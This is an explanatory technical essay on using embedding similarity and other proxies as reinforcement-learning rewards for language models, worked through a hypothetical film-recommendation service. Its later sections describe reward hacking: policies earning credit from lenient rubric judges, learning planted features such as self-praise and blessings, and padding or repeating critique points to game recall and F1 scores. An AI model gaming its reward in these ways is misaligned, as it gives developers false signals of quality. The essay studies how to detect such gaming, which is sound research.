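The formula (cos + 1)/2 rescales the cosine from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. Standardizing undoes this linear change, so the formula matters only when developers add other rewards. *Calibration-Reasoning Framework for Descriptive Speech Quality Assessment* (2026) uses it to score descriptions of faults in audio, and adds 1 when the model's numerical quality score exactly matches the reference. The gap of 0.07 between the best and worst cosines in the example would shrink to 0.035, so an exact match would count far more than the difference in cosine. But if all the outputs in a group match, the bonus cancels out and the cosine alone determines the advantages.

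The fourth-power reward clips negative cosines to 0 and increases the differences between high ones. This sharpening barely changes the advantages here, but it matters more in algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (Plashchinsky, 2025) uses the fourth power with PPO, an older algorithm. In that version of PPO, a second model predicts the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. Sharpening increases the gap between the best and worst texts in the example from 0.07 to 0.18, and the size of the gap therefore affects training.

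The threshold version gives no credit for similarity up to a chosen level τ:

*R* = 0 if cos ≤ τ, and (cos − τ)/(1 − τ) otherwise.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used this formula to train a model in Tibetan. They set τ at about the level the model had reached after brief supervised training, so that the reward would ignore differences between poor outputs. But if every output in a group falls below τ, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that request.

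Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Nearly all explanations had high cosines with each other, so the researchers subtracted a baseline:

*R* = 4 × [cos(output, reference) − cos(output, average)],

where "average" is the mean embedding of a random sample of texts from their dataset. They present this as a way to spread the rewards between 0 and 1, but it can also change which output wins. Suppose one explanation has a cosine of 0.85 with the reference and 0.75 with the average, and a more generic one has cosines of 0.86 and 0.80. The generic explanation is slightly closer to the reference, but it earns 0.24 and the specific one earns 0.40. This gives some protection against bland text that resembles every reference a little.

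### Adding checks and limiting drift

Cosine similarity misses some faults that a simple rule can catch. The encoder in the Tibetan study handled several languages, so an answer that mixed Tibetan and Chinese might still have scored well. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a check on which scripts the output used:

*R* = 1.5 × *R*(similarity) + 1.0 × *R*(language),

where *R*(language) is 1 for consistent output and 0 for mixed output. They describe the check as a hard constraint, but a sum allows exceptions. A mixed answer still wins if its similarity reward is more than 0.67 higher than that of a consistent one. Such a large gap is probably rare within a group. Developers who want a true constraint can set the whole reward to 0 when the check fails.

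The film service could check that the title exists, that the text has about sixty words and that it doesn't repeat the viewer's request. Its perturbation tests showed that cosine similarity could miss failures on these checks or penalise them too weakly.

Developers also penalize the policy for moving too far from the model they started with. The usual objective is

average reward − β × *D*(π, π₀),

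where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. The drift *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over texts *y* that the policy writes. If those texts are typically 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, *D* is about 1. With β = 0.05, the value that Pappone and colleagues chose, the penalty is then 0.05.

GRPO weakens this penalty when the cosines are close together, because it standardizes the rewards but not the penalty. In the film example, dividing by 0.0255 multiplies the reward differences by about 39, so a β of 0.05 restrains the policy only about as much as a β of 0.0013 would with the original rewards. Developers who copy β from another project may get much less protection than they expect.

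### Why developers use it

The main argument for embedding similarity is that it distinguishes between imperfect outputs. A reward for exactly reproducing the critic's sixty words would almost always be 0, and so would the advantages. Cosine similarity gives partial credit to a recommendation that names the right film but has the wrong emphasis, and the policy can improve from there.

A similarity reward also lets a policy keep its own phrasing as long as the encoder places its text near the reference, whereas supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the reference's exact words. Zhang and colleagues argue that this flexibility also helps a model keep abilities it already had.

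The main saving from reference-based rewards is in labelling, because references may already exist and developers don't need to collect preferences. The saving in computing time can be small. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU, the word-overlap score from machine translation, could be up to 48 times faster to calculate than a score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. But most of a training step is spent on other work, such as generating the outputs. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 122.4 seconds per step with BLEU and 131.6 with a reward model, so steps with the reward model took about 8% longer.

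### When the main evidence is the reward itself

PGSRM directly tests the claim about partial credit. Plashchinsky trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to imitate answers from GPT-4o mini. The five tasks were mixing colours, giving antonyms, categorizing words, copying sentences and rewriting happy sentences as sad ones. Each run lasted 100,000 episodes, with one output per episode. The comparison runs used a binary reward of 1 for an exact match (or, for the sad sentences, for passing a template check) and 0 otherwise.

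The binary reward stayed near zero on every task. The similarity reward rose to about 0.7–0.8 for antonyms, 0.35–0.5 for categories and 0.6–0.8 for copying. So the policies learned to raise the similarity reward, but exact matches were too rare to teach GPT-2 much.

It is much weaker evidence that the models learned the tasks. The two reward curves use different scales, so the same outputs could score 0.5 on one and 0 on the other. An average reward of 0.7 for copying could mean that 70% of the copies were perfect and the rest scored 0, or that none was perfect but all had a cosine of about 0.91, since 0.91⁴ ≈ 0.7. Running the binary checker on the models trained with similarity would distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only curves for reward, entropy and drift.

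Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are. On the sad-sentence task, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while entropy fell towards zero. Plashchinsky suggests that the model had found a family of negative rewrites that scored well and kept using it. This might be a sensible strategy, or the model might be repeating a stock phrase that ignores most of the original sentence. Plashchinsky acknowledges that generic responses can exploit this reward, but the experiment had no human evaluation to check whether they did.

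In *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2026) build a reward from a weighted distance between the embeddings of the correct label and the generated answer. On a reasoning task, training with this reward matched reinforcement learning with ground-truth rewards. This is encouraging for tasks where a label exists but is awkward to check automatically. It is little evidence that the method would work for film recommendations, because an answer far from the label is usually wrong on a reasoning task but not necessarily when recommending films.

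### Medical explanations and Tibetan headlines

Pappone and colleagues' task falls between these extremes. Each exam question has one right answer, but a tutor can explain it in many ways. Their reward was the sum of the similarity score, one point for the correct answer, one point for the right format and a reward for including some reasoning. They then replaced the similarity score with other scores and asked three language models to compare the resulting explanations without being told which model had written each one. Elo ratings, a system from chess, turn these comparisons into scores on a single scale.

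| Explanation reward | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity and ROUGE | 1542 |
| ROUGE | 1507 |
| A language-model judge | 1481 |
| None (baseline model) | 1467 |

Similarity's 87-point lead over the baseline corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. In a related test, the models' accuracy was 58% whether the explanation reward was similarity, ROUGE or a judge, compared with 46.5% for the baseline. This suggests the accuracy gain came from something the three runs shared, such as the reward for correct answers, and that similarity mainly affected the explanations. The evidence for better explanations comes only from model judges, and a company that wanted to improve its exam-preparation product commissioned the work.

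In the Tibetan study, Zhang and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 supervised examples so that it could at least write in the right script. They then trained it with similarity as the reward, using eight outputs per prompt. On translation between Tibetan and Chinese, average similarity to the reference rose from 0.56 to 0.72, and BLEU, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. On headlines, similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.64 and ROUGE from 0.22 to 0.25. The word-overlap scores are better evidence than the similarity scores, although they depend on the same references.

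The harder comparison was with a model that had received supervised fine-tuning on all the data.

| | Supervised | Similarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: similarity to reference | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Translation: GPT-5.2 prefers | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Headlines: similarity to reference | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Headlines: GPT-5.2 prefers | 35.1% | 51.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced higher similarity on both tasks, even though only the other method rewarded similarity directly. It is therefore a better first choice for developers who want outputs close to their references. It also clearly won the translation comparison, where learning the reference's wording helps because a sentence usually has only a few good translations. For headlines, where an article can have many good ones, GPT-5.2 preferred the model rewarded for similarity.

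The result on Tibetan headlines is the most relevant to the film service, but no people judged the outputs. The researchers chose Tibetan because language models handle it poorly, and they do not show how well GPT-5.2 can judge headlines in it. A few hundred comparisons by Tibetan readers would make the result much more convincing.

The model trained on similarity also scored higher on a Chinese reading test after learning translation (47.0 against 41.8), so it had kept more of its general ability. Smaller changes to the model are unlikely to be the whole explanation, even though its learning rate was 40 times lower, because the two models' predictions on Chinese text had moved about equally far from the original model's on average. After training on headlines, the models' reading scores differed by less than one point.

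Zhang and colleagues also tested several combinations of rewards on translation. Similarity plus the language check reached a similarity of 0.72, while BLEU plus the check reached 0.64. That comparison favours the embedding reward, because similarity was both the reward and the measure of success. Combining BLEU and similarity without the language check reached only 0.23, down from 0.56 at the start of training. They report that models trained without the check often mixed the two languages. But if mixed text had merely exploited a flaw in the encoder, similarity should have stayed high, so something else probably went wrong in that run as well.

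### Four rewards in the same setup

Li and colleagues' experiment is a more demanding test because it compared four rewards on open-ended questions and included human ratings. Three of the rewards were ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GRM-LLaMA-3B, the scorer that rewarded long answers. The fourth was their own PrefBERT, a small model that processes the reference and the output together and predicts the output's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained it on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, after converting the ratings to that scale.

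They trained models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO with four outputs per prompt. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4's rating | 3B, GPT-4's rating | 3B, people's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B reward | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
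| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

With BERTScore as the reward, the smaller model got much worse. GPT-4 gave 39% of its answers a 4 or 5 before training and 6.5% afterwards. GPT-4 rated the larger model slightly lower after training, and people rated it about the same as before. The larger model's answers also got slightly shorter, from 194 words to 180, so GPT-4's preference for long answers could explain the small drop. There are no human ratings for the smaller model, but its 0.74-point drop in GPT-4's ratings is too large to dismiss as an effect of answer length.

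Li and colleagues call the answers from the models trained on ROUGE and BERTScore generic. When a prompt asked them to categorize machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, these models tended to define each term instead. A definition shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with a correct answer, so it may score well. The rewards also changed little during training, by 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore, and Li and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak.

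PrefBERT's advantage is smaller than it appears from GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 rated the larger model 0.39 points higher after training, but people rated it only 0.15 points higher. The trained model wrote 258 words on average, a third more than before, and used structured formatting in 81% of its answers instead of 29%. Some annotators found the formatting easier to read, so it may have been a real improvement. The human ratings contain an error, because the overall rating of 3.36 is lower than the rating on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). If those three are right, people's preference for PrefBERT was stronger than the table shows.

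This experiment shows that a reward based on embeddings and references can fail on open-ended questions while a scorer trained on ratings does better with the same references. It doesn't directly test the cosine between two whole texts, because BERTScore compares individual tokens.

### Simple rewards that worked

A crude comparison with references can still be a useful reward. Before training on BLEU, Chang and colleagues checked how often it matched people's choices between chatbot answers. With five references written by language models, BLEU matched them 74.2% of the time. The larger of two reward models did so 77.6% of the time (the paper also gives 75.6%), and always choosing the longer answer did so 65.1% of the time.

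Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model gave over 72% agreement, but one from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is worse than the length rule. References much longer than the answers also lowered agreement.

The researchers then trained on 5,000 prompts for which the starting model had low BLEU scores. Jiang and colleagues later used a BLEU reward as one of the baselines for their method, RLVRR. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B but used different data and benchmarks, so figures in the table can be compared only within a column.

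| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 31.6 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | – | 39.8 |

BLEU did far better than a random reward in both studies, so the references provided useful information. But it beat supervised fine-tuning in one study and lost to it in the other. The choice of prompts may explain this difference, since Chang and colleagues found that BLEU worked best on difficult prompts and Jiang and colleagues sampled theirs at random. The references in the later study may also have been easier to imitate because GPT-4o mini wrote all of them. Chang and colleagues have stronger evidence of quality, because human evaluators rated their models' answers about as highly as those from models trained with a reward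 model.

RLVRR replaces overall similarity with more specific checks. A language model extracts the key points of a reference and a few keywords for each. For each point, the reward is

length of the longest common subsequence of keywords / length of the longer keyword list.

The common subsequence contains keywords that appear in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily next to each other. Suppose the critic's keywords are "bear", "gentle" and "London", in that order. An output with "gentle", "bear" and "London" has a common subsequence of two, so it scores 2/3. An output that contains the critic's list twice has six keywords but a common subsequence of three, so it scores 1/2. The final reward averages this content score with a style score from short programs that check features such as length and formatting.

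The penalty for repetition was essential. When Jiang and colleagues kept the same references and keywords but rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the output, the smaller model wrote very long answers to include more of them. Its benchmark average fell from 31.1, the best result in the study, to 17.8, one of the worst. With no content reward, it had reached 18.1.

### How much the reference settles

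These results make more sense given how much a reference determines what a good answer looks like. It determines a maths answer almost completely and a translation to a large extent. For many chatbot requests, it determines the facts and the format. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the world population in 2000 in English and Ukrainian. BLEU scores the better answer higher partly because it has the right headings and the figure 6.1 billion.

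A good answer should also score well when it is worded differently. BLEU did poorly on maths and reasoning prompts, probably because people can write equivalent expressions in different ways. An encoder might handle some of these variations better, but it could also give a high score to a familiar sentence with a wrong number in it.

For the film service, similarity to the critic's text is a poor measure of whether a recommendation is good. Suppose ten films would suit a request equally well. Recommendations of the critic's choice have a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the critic's text, and recommendations of the other nine have about 0.83. When a group contains the critic's choice, the other good recommendations will tend to get negative advantages. The policy will learn to guess the critic's favourites, and may start recommending a few of them for almost every request.

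Using several references reduces this problem if they cover different good answers. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, using three references instead of one raised the average benchmark score only from 30.7 to 31.1, but those benchmarks mostly test whether a model follows instructions. When a request has dozens of good answers, even three references would leave most of them out.

Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* compares the average embedding of the model's outputs with the average embedding of real completions. If two critics' texts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5). A policy that writes each kind of text half the time matches this average exactly. A policy that always writes a blend, with the embedding (0.71, 0.71), is 0.29 away from it. The method can therefore reward variety where the mean cosine rewards a compromise, but it still treats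 the existing texts as the standard.

### The ceiling set by imitation

No output can receive a higher reward than a copy of the reference. Plashchinsky notes that a model trained this way cannot systematically outperform its teacher in embedding space and will reproduce the teacher's errors and biases. An improvement that moves the text away from the reference lowers the reward.

Rewarding similarity to reference texts can make a good model worse. Many of Li and colleagues' references were casual Reddit posts or answers from an older language model. Supervised fine-tuning on them lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GPT-4 rating from 3.21 to 2.57. Training with the ROUGE and BERTScore rewards instead lowered it to 2.62 and 2.47, respectively. All three methods moved the model towards the same texts and produced similar ratings, as we would expect if the references were worse than what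 the model could already write. The larger model's rating fell further under supervised fine-tuning, from 3.59 to 2.59, but only slightly under the two rewards, so poor references are probably only part of the explanation.

The film service can check for this before training by asking viewers to compare version B's recommendations with the critic's. If viewers already prefer version B's, rewarding it for resembling the critic will tend to remove that advantage.

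## What happens when a model is trained hard against a proxy

A proxy can agree well with viewers on version B's recommendations and still fail as a training reward. The texts the proxy overrates may be rare at first, but they become common once the policy learns to write them.

### How a rare output takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small example in which a model answers a request with one of three outputs. The numbers are Gans's, but the descriptions are adapted to the film service.

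| Output | Probability | Quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific recommendation | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| A vague recommendation | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| A string of the critic's favourite phrases | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% quality and 40% an unrelated feature that the third output has a lot of. The proxy looks excellent on ordinary outputs. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, and when two random outputs differ, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. A test on 50 random outputs would include one string of phrases on average, and 36% of such tests would include none.

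Now suppose the service generates *n* outputs for each request and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The string of phrases wins whenever it appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The vague text wins only if all *n* outputs are vague, with probability 0.49ⁿ. The expected quality is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| *n* | Chance that the string of phrases wins | Expected quality | Expected proxy score |
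|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 | 0.613 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.635 |

A little selection helps because it removes most of the vague texts. By *n* = 4 few remain, and further selection mostly picks more strings of phrases. From *n* = 19 onwards, the service would do better to show viewers the first text the model writes. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at that column would see slow, steady progress.

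Gans uses the example to study training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under that objective multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Expected quality is 0.82 at β = 0.1, 0.85 at β = 0.02 and 0.55 at β = 0.005. It falls to 0.4 as β approaches 0, because the policy writes almost only strings of phrases. A moderate penalty therefore gives better results than a very strong or very weak one, but developers can't tell from the proxy score which value is moderate.

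### How far to move from the starting model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), measured this rise and fall in language models. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The researchers used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, optimized outputs against the proxies, and plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. When a system keeps the best of *n* outputs and no two tie, this divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

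Two formulas fitted the gain in the gold score. For best-of-*n* selection,

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*),

and for reinforcement learning,

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

In both, *a* describes the early gain and *b* how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The constants differ between the two methods and between proxies. The first curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and the second at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). For example, if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 148 outputs, and returns to its starting value at *d* = 4.

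Developers can't know *a* and *b* in advance, because estimating them takes the measurements of true quality that the proxy was supposed to replace. The gold standard was also a model, so the curves show what happens when developers optimize one model's score in place of another's. They leave out any fault that people would notice but neither model detects.

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a permitted divergence of *K*, they prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

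σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible responses, and *p* is the share of them that suit a given request. The square root of a logarithm appears because the best of *m* random draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log *m*) above the average. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, so even perfect use of the data amounts to picking the best of 2*M* candidates, or of 2*pM* if only some suit the request.

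The smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*) sets the limit. While *K* is smaller, letting the policy move further can improve it. Once *K* is larger, the policy can learn nothing more from the comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues warn that further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They recommend letting *K* grow in line with log(*pM*).

More data raises the ceiling slowly. If *p* = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises it by 14%. The formula is also hard to use for choosing a setting in a real training run, because nobody knows *p*. With 1,000 comparisons, log(*pM*) is 6.9 if *p* is 1 and 2.3 if *p* is 0.01. In best-of-*n* sampling, these values correspond to keeping the best of about 2,700 outputs and the best of 27, respectively.

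Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects a proxy, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*), then found the highest gold score each could reach by selecting among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which shape is right, but curves based on √*M* and *M* fitted much worse (80.3% and 57.1%). The finding that more data brings sharply diminishing returns is therefore solid, at least for this gold model. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, which could have found outputs that the starting model almost never writes.

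### Why rare, large errors do the most damage

The theory also assumes that quality follows a normal distribution, and its proofs use an ideal proxy that equals the average true quality given the data. Real proxies can occasionally make enormous errors, which matter far more under selection than their frequency suggests.

The table compares two proxies by the average gain in quality from using each to pick the best of *n* texts. Each proxy equals quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The first proxy's errors are normally distributed, also with a standard deviation of 1. The second proxy is exactly right on 99% of texts and scores the rest 10 points too high. The two sets of errors have almost the same variance, so both proxies have a correlation of 0.71 with quality.

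| *n* | Normal errors | Rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

With normal errors, a very high score takes both luck and quality, so half of the winner's advantage on the proxy reflects quality, however large *n* becomes. With rare, large errors, the winner among 256 texts is nearly always one that received the 10-point error, and those texts are no better than average.

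A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, selecting hard enough on the proxy can remove nearly all the gain in quality. Quality falls below its starting level, as in Gans's example, only if the overrated texts are also worse than average. That is likely in practice, because a text that uses some of its sixty words on phrases the critic rates highly has fewer left for the viewer's request.

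A correlation can't distinguish the two proxies, and a test on 100 random texts would contain about one of the large errors. Deliberately bad texts, such as a copy of the prompt, are therefore a better test of a proxy that will be used as a reward than another hundred ordinary texts.

### A judge that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent measurements in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that marked each answer against a rubric written for that question. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics for evaluation only.

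Before training, GPT-4o-mini's judgements matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92% of each. Many developers would accept 83% agreement, particularly from a cheap judge.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. They calculated the rubric-weighted share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

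| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The first figures are high partly because a judge's random errors tend to show up as new credit, so the increase is more informative than the starting level. By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel judged that about two-thirds of what the policy was newly rewarded for was missing from its answers. The problem was visible in the reward curves, where GPT-4o-mini's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

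A language model sorted 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 33%, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied one. In 21%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion, and in 18% the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made. If the film service's rubric required a connection to a film the viewer liked and a reason for the connection, a policy might learn to put the title in every text and leave out the reason. The mix of causes hardly changed during training, and GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

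### When the rubric is at fault

Using a more accurate judge in training solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall quality fell by 1.02. The rubrics help explain these changes, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.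 During training, the share of criteria for desired content that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of criteria on errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

No people took part in this comparison, and asking the judges to score conciseness may have made them stricter about length. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, and they describe their evidence about the rubrics as correlational. But language-model judges usually favour long answers, so that bias can't easily explain a strong preference for the shorter ones.

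The case also shows that an outside benchmark can be falsely reassuring. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved to the end. HealthBench scores therefore revealed the weak judge. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76% of their weight rewards including content. The score of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept rising even though the panel, judging without a rubric, liked its answers less than the original model's.

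### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which faults a judge has or when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the faults themselves. Their reward was

judge's rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus was 1 if the output contained a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing and explicit self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health advice, which made eight runs.

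The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step when the total reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs.

| Dataset | Feature | Exploitation starts at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
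| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, compares the odds of finding the feature in successful outputs with the odds in unsuccessful ones. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful outputs. The policy exploited such features late, perhaps because the rubric score discouraged them at first. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that developers should worry most about features that often accompany good work. For the film service, that might be extra detail, which viewers like in moderation.

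Late discovery did little to limit a feature's spread. In every run but one, the share of outputs with the feature grew by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of when it began to rise. The exception was the format, which the untrained model could produce on request only 66% of the time. A short trial run could therefore miss a fault that becomes widespread a few hundred steps later.

The damage showed on only some benchmarks. On an instruction-following test, the untrained model scored 31.7, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chatbot answers, the three models scored 10.3, 8.5 and 10.5, in the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the learned habits happened to suit Arena-Hard's judge.

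They also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It receives the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses what has changed, measures how often that feature appears and narrows down when the change began. The best version's estimate of that point was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six cases, and giving one of them the scores did not help. A text that ends with a blessing may look harmless until it is compared with texts from 200 steps earlier, none of which ended that way. All six runs contained exploitation, so these figures don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

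### Critics that listed everything

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, describes two further exploits found while training models to judge pairs of answers. Each model critiques both answers and then picks one. With only two choices, it can pick correctly for a bad reason. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where it picked correctly. The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that matched a human critic's. They measured similarity by asking a language model to extract the points both critiques made, rather than by using embeddings.

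At first they rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. A version of recall had been the most accurate measure they tried, at 94% in a check on 49 hand-labelled critiques. But the model learned to make too many points. If a human critic makes two points and the model makes ten, including those two, its recall is perfect even if the other eight are worthless. The training reward rose while benchmark scores fell.

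They switched to F1, which also accounts for precision and so penalizes irrelevant points. In long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Repetition can raise the score, as an invented example shows. The human makes points P and Q, and the model makes P and two wrong points. Its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.4, below the 0.5 needed for the reward. If the model states P four more times and the scorer counts each repetition, precision rises to 5/7 and F1 to 0.59, so the model gets the reward without adding a new point.

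The signs Wang and colleagues describe were extremely long responses, an implausible rise in the similarity reward and a drop in how often the model picked the better answer. They then told the scorer to check for repetition first. They give no figures for either exploit, so it is unclear how much quality was lost or how completely the new instruction worked. But the film service could easily have the same problem if it rewarded a policy for covering the critic's points.

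### What to watch during training

The training reward kept rising in each of these studies, so the developers need measurements besides the reward. Suppose the film service trains with cosine similarity to the critic's texts and evaluates a checkpoint every 100 steps on the same 400 held-out requests. A judge from a different model family rates the outputs and compares them with version B's. The figures are invented.

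| Step | Mean cosine | Judge's win rate over B | Correlation of cosine with judge's ratings, within requests | Mean words | Different films per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.835 | 50% | 0.45 | 61 | 83 |
| 100 | 0.852 | 57% | 0.41 | 62 | 71 |
| 200 | 0.866 | 58% | 0.24 | 64 | 48 |
| 300 | 0.875 | 49% | 0.08 | 64 | 26 |

The independent win rate is the most direct check. Here it shows that training helped at first but that the gain was gone by step 300. But each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so 57% and 58% are indistinguishable, and a slow decline could go unnoticed for several checkpoints.

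The correlation gives an earlier warning, since it has already fallen by step 200. The service has to calculate it from several outputs per request, sampled from the current policy, because version B's old outputs would keep giving 0.45. The correlation may have fallen because the policy is exploiting the proxy, or because the policy's outputs have become so similar in quality that the proxy's ordinary errors obscure the remaining differences. For example, if quality and error start with equal variance, halving the standard deviation of quality lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.45 without any exploitation. In both cases the policy has little left to learn from the proxy, so the developers can take the fall seriously without knowing its cause.

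Length and variety are very easy to measure, but each measure detects only the kind of fault that somebody expected. A growing word count would have exposed the reward model that favoured long answers in Li and colleagues' experiment, as well as the repeated critiques. Word count doesn't help with the policy in this table, which recommends the same few films to everybody. Counting the different films catches that fault, but it would miss a policy that added a line of self-praise to every text.

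Reading the outputs can reveal faults that nobody expected. The service should compare the highest-scoring texts from early and late checkpoints, since the planted biases were easiest to spot as changes over time. Someone who reads 20 random texts will almost certainly see a habit that appears in 20% of outputs, but has only a one in three chance of seeing one that appears in 2%. This is a good reason to read the highest-scoring texts instead. Readers will still overlook faults that look like good writing, such as an invented detail about a film they haven't seen.

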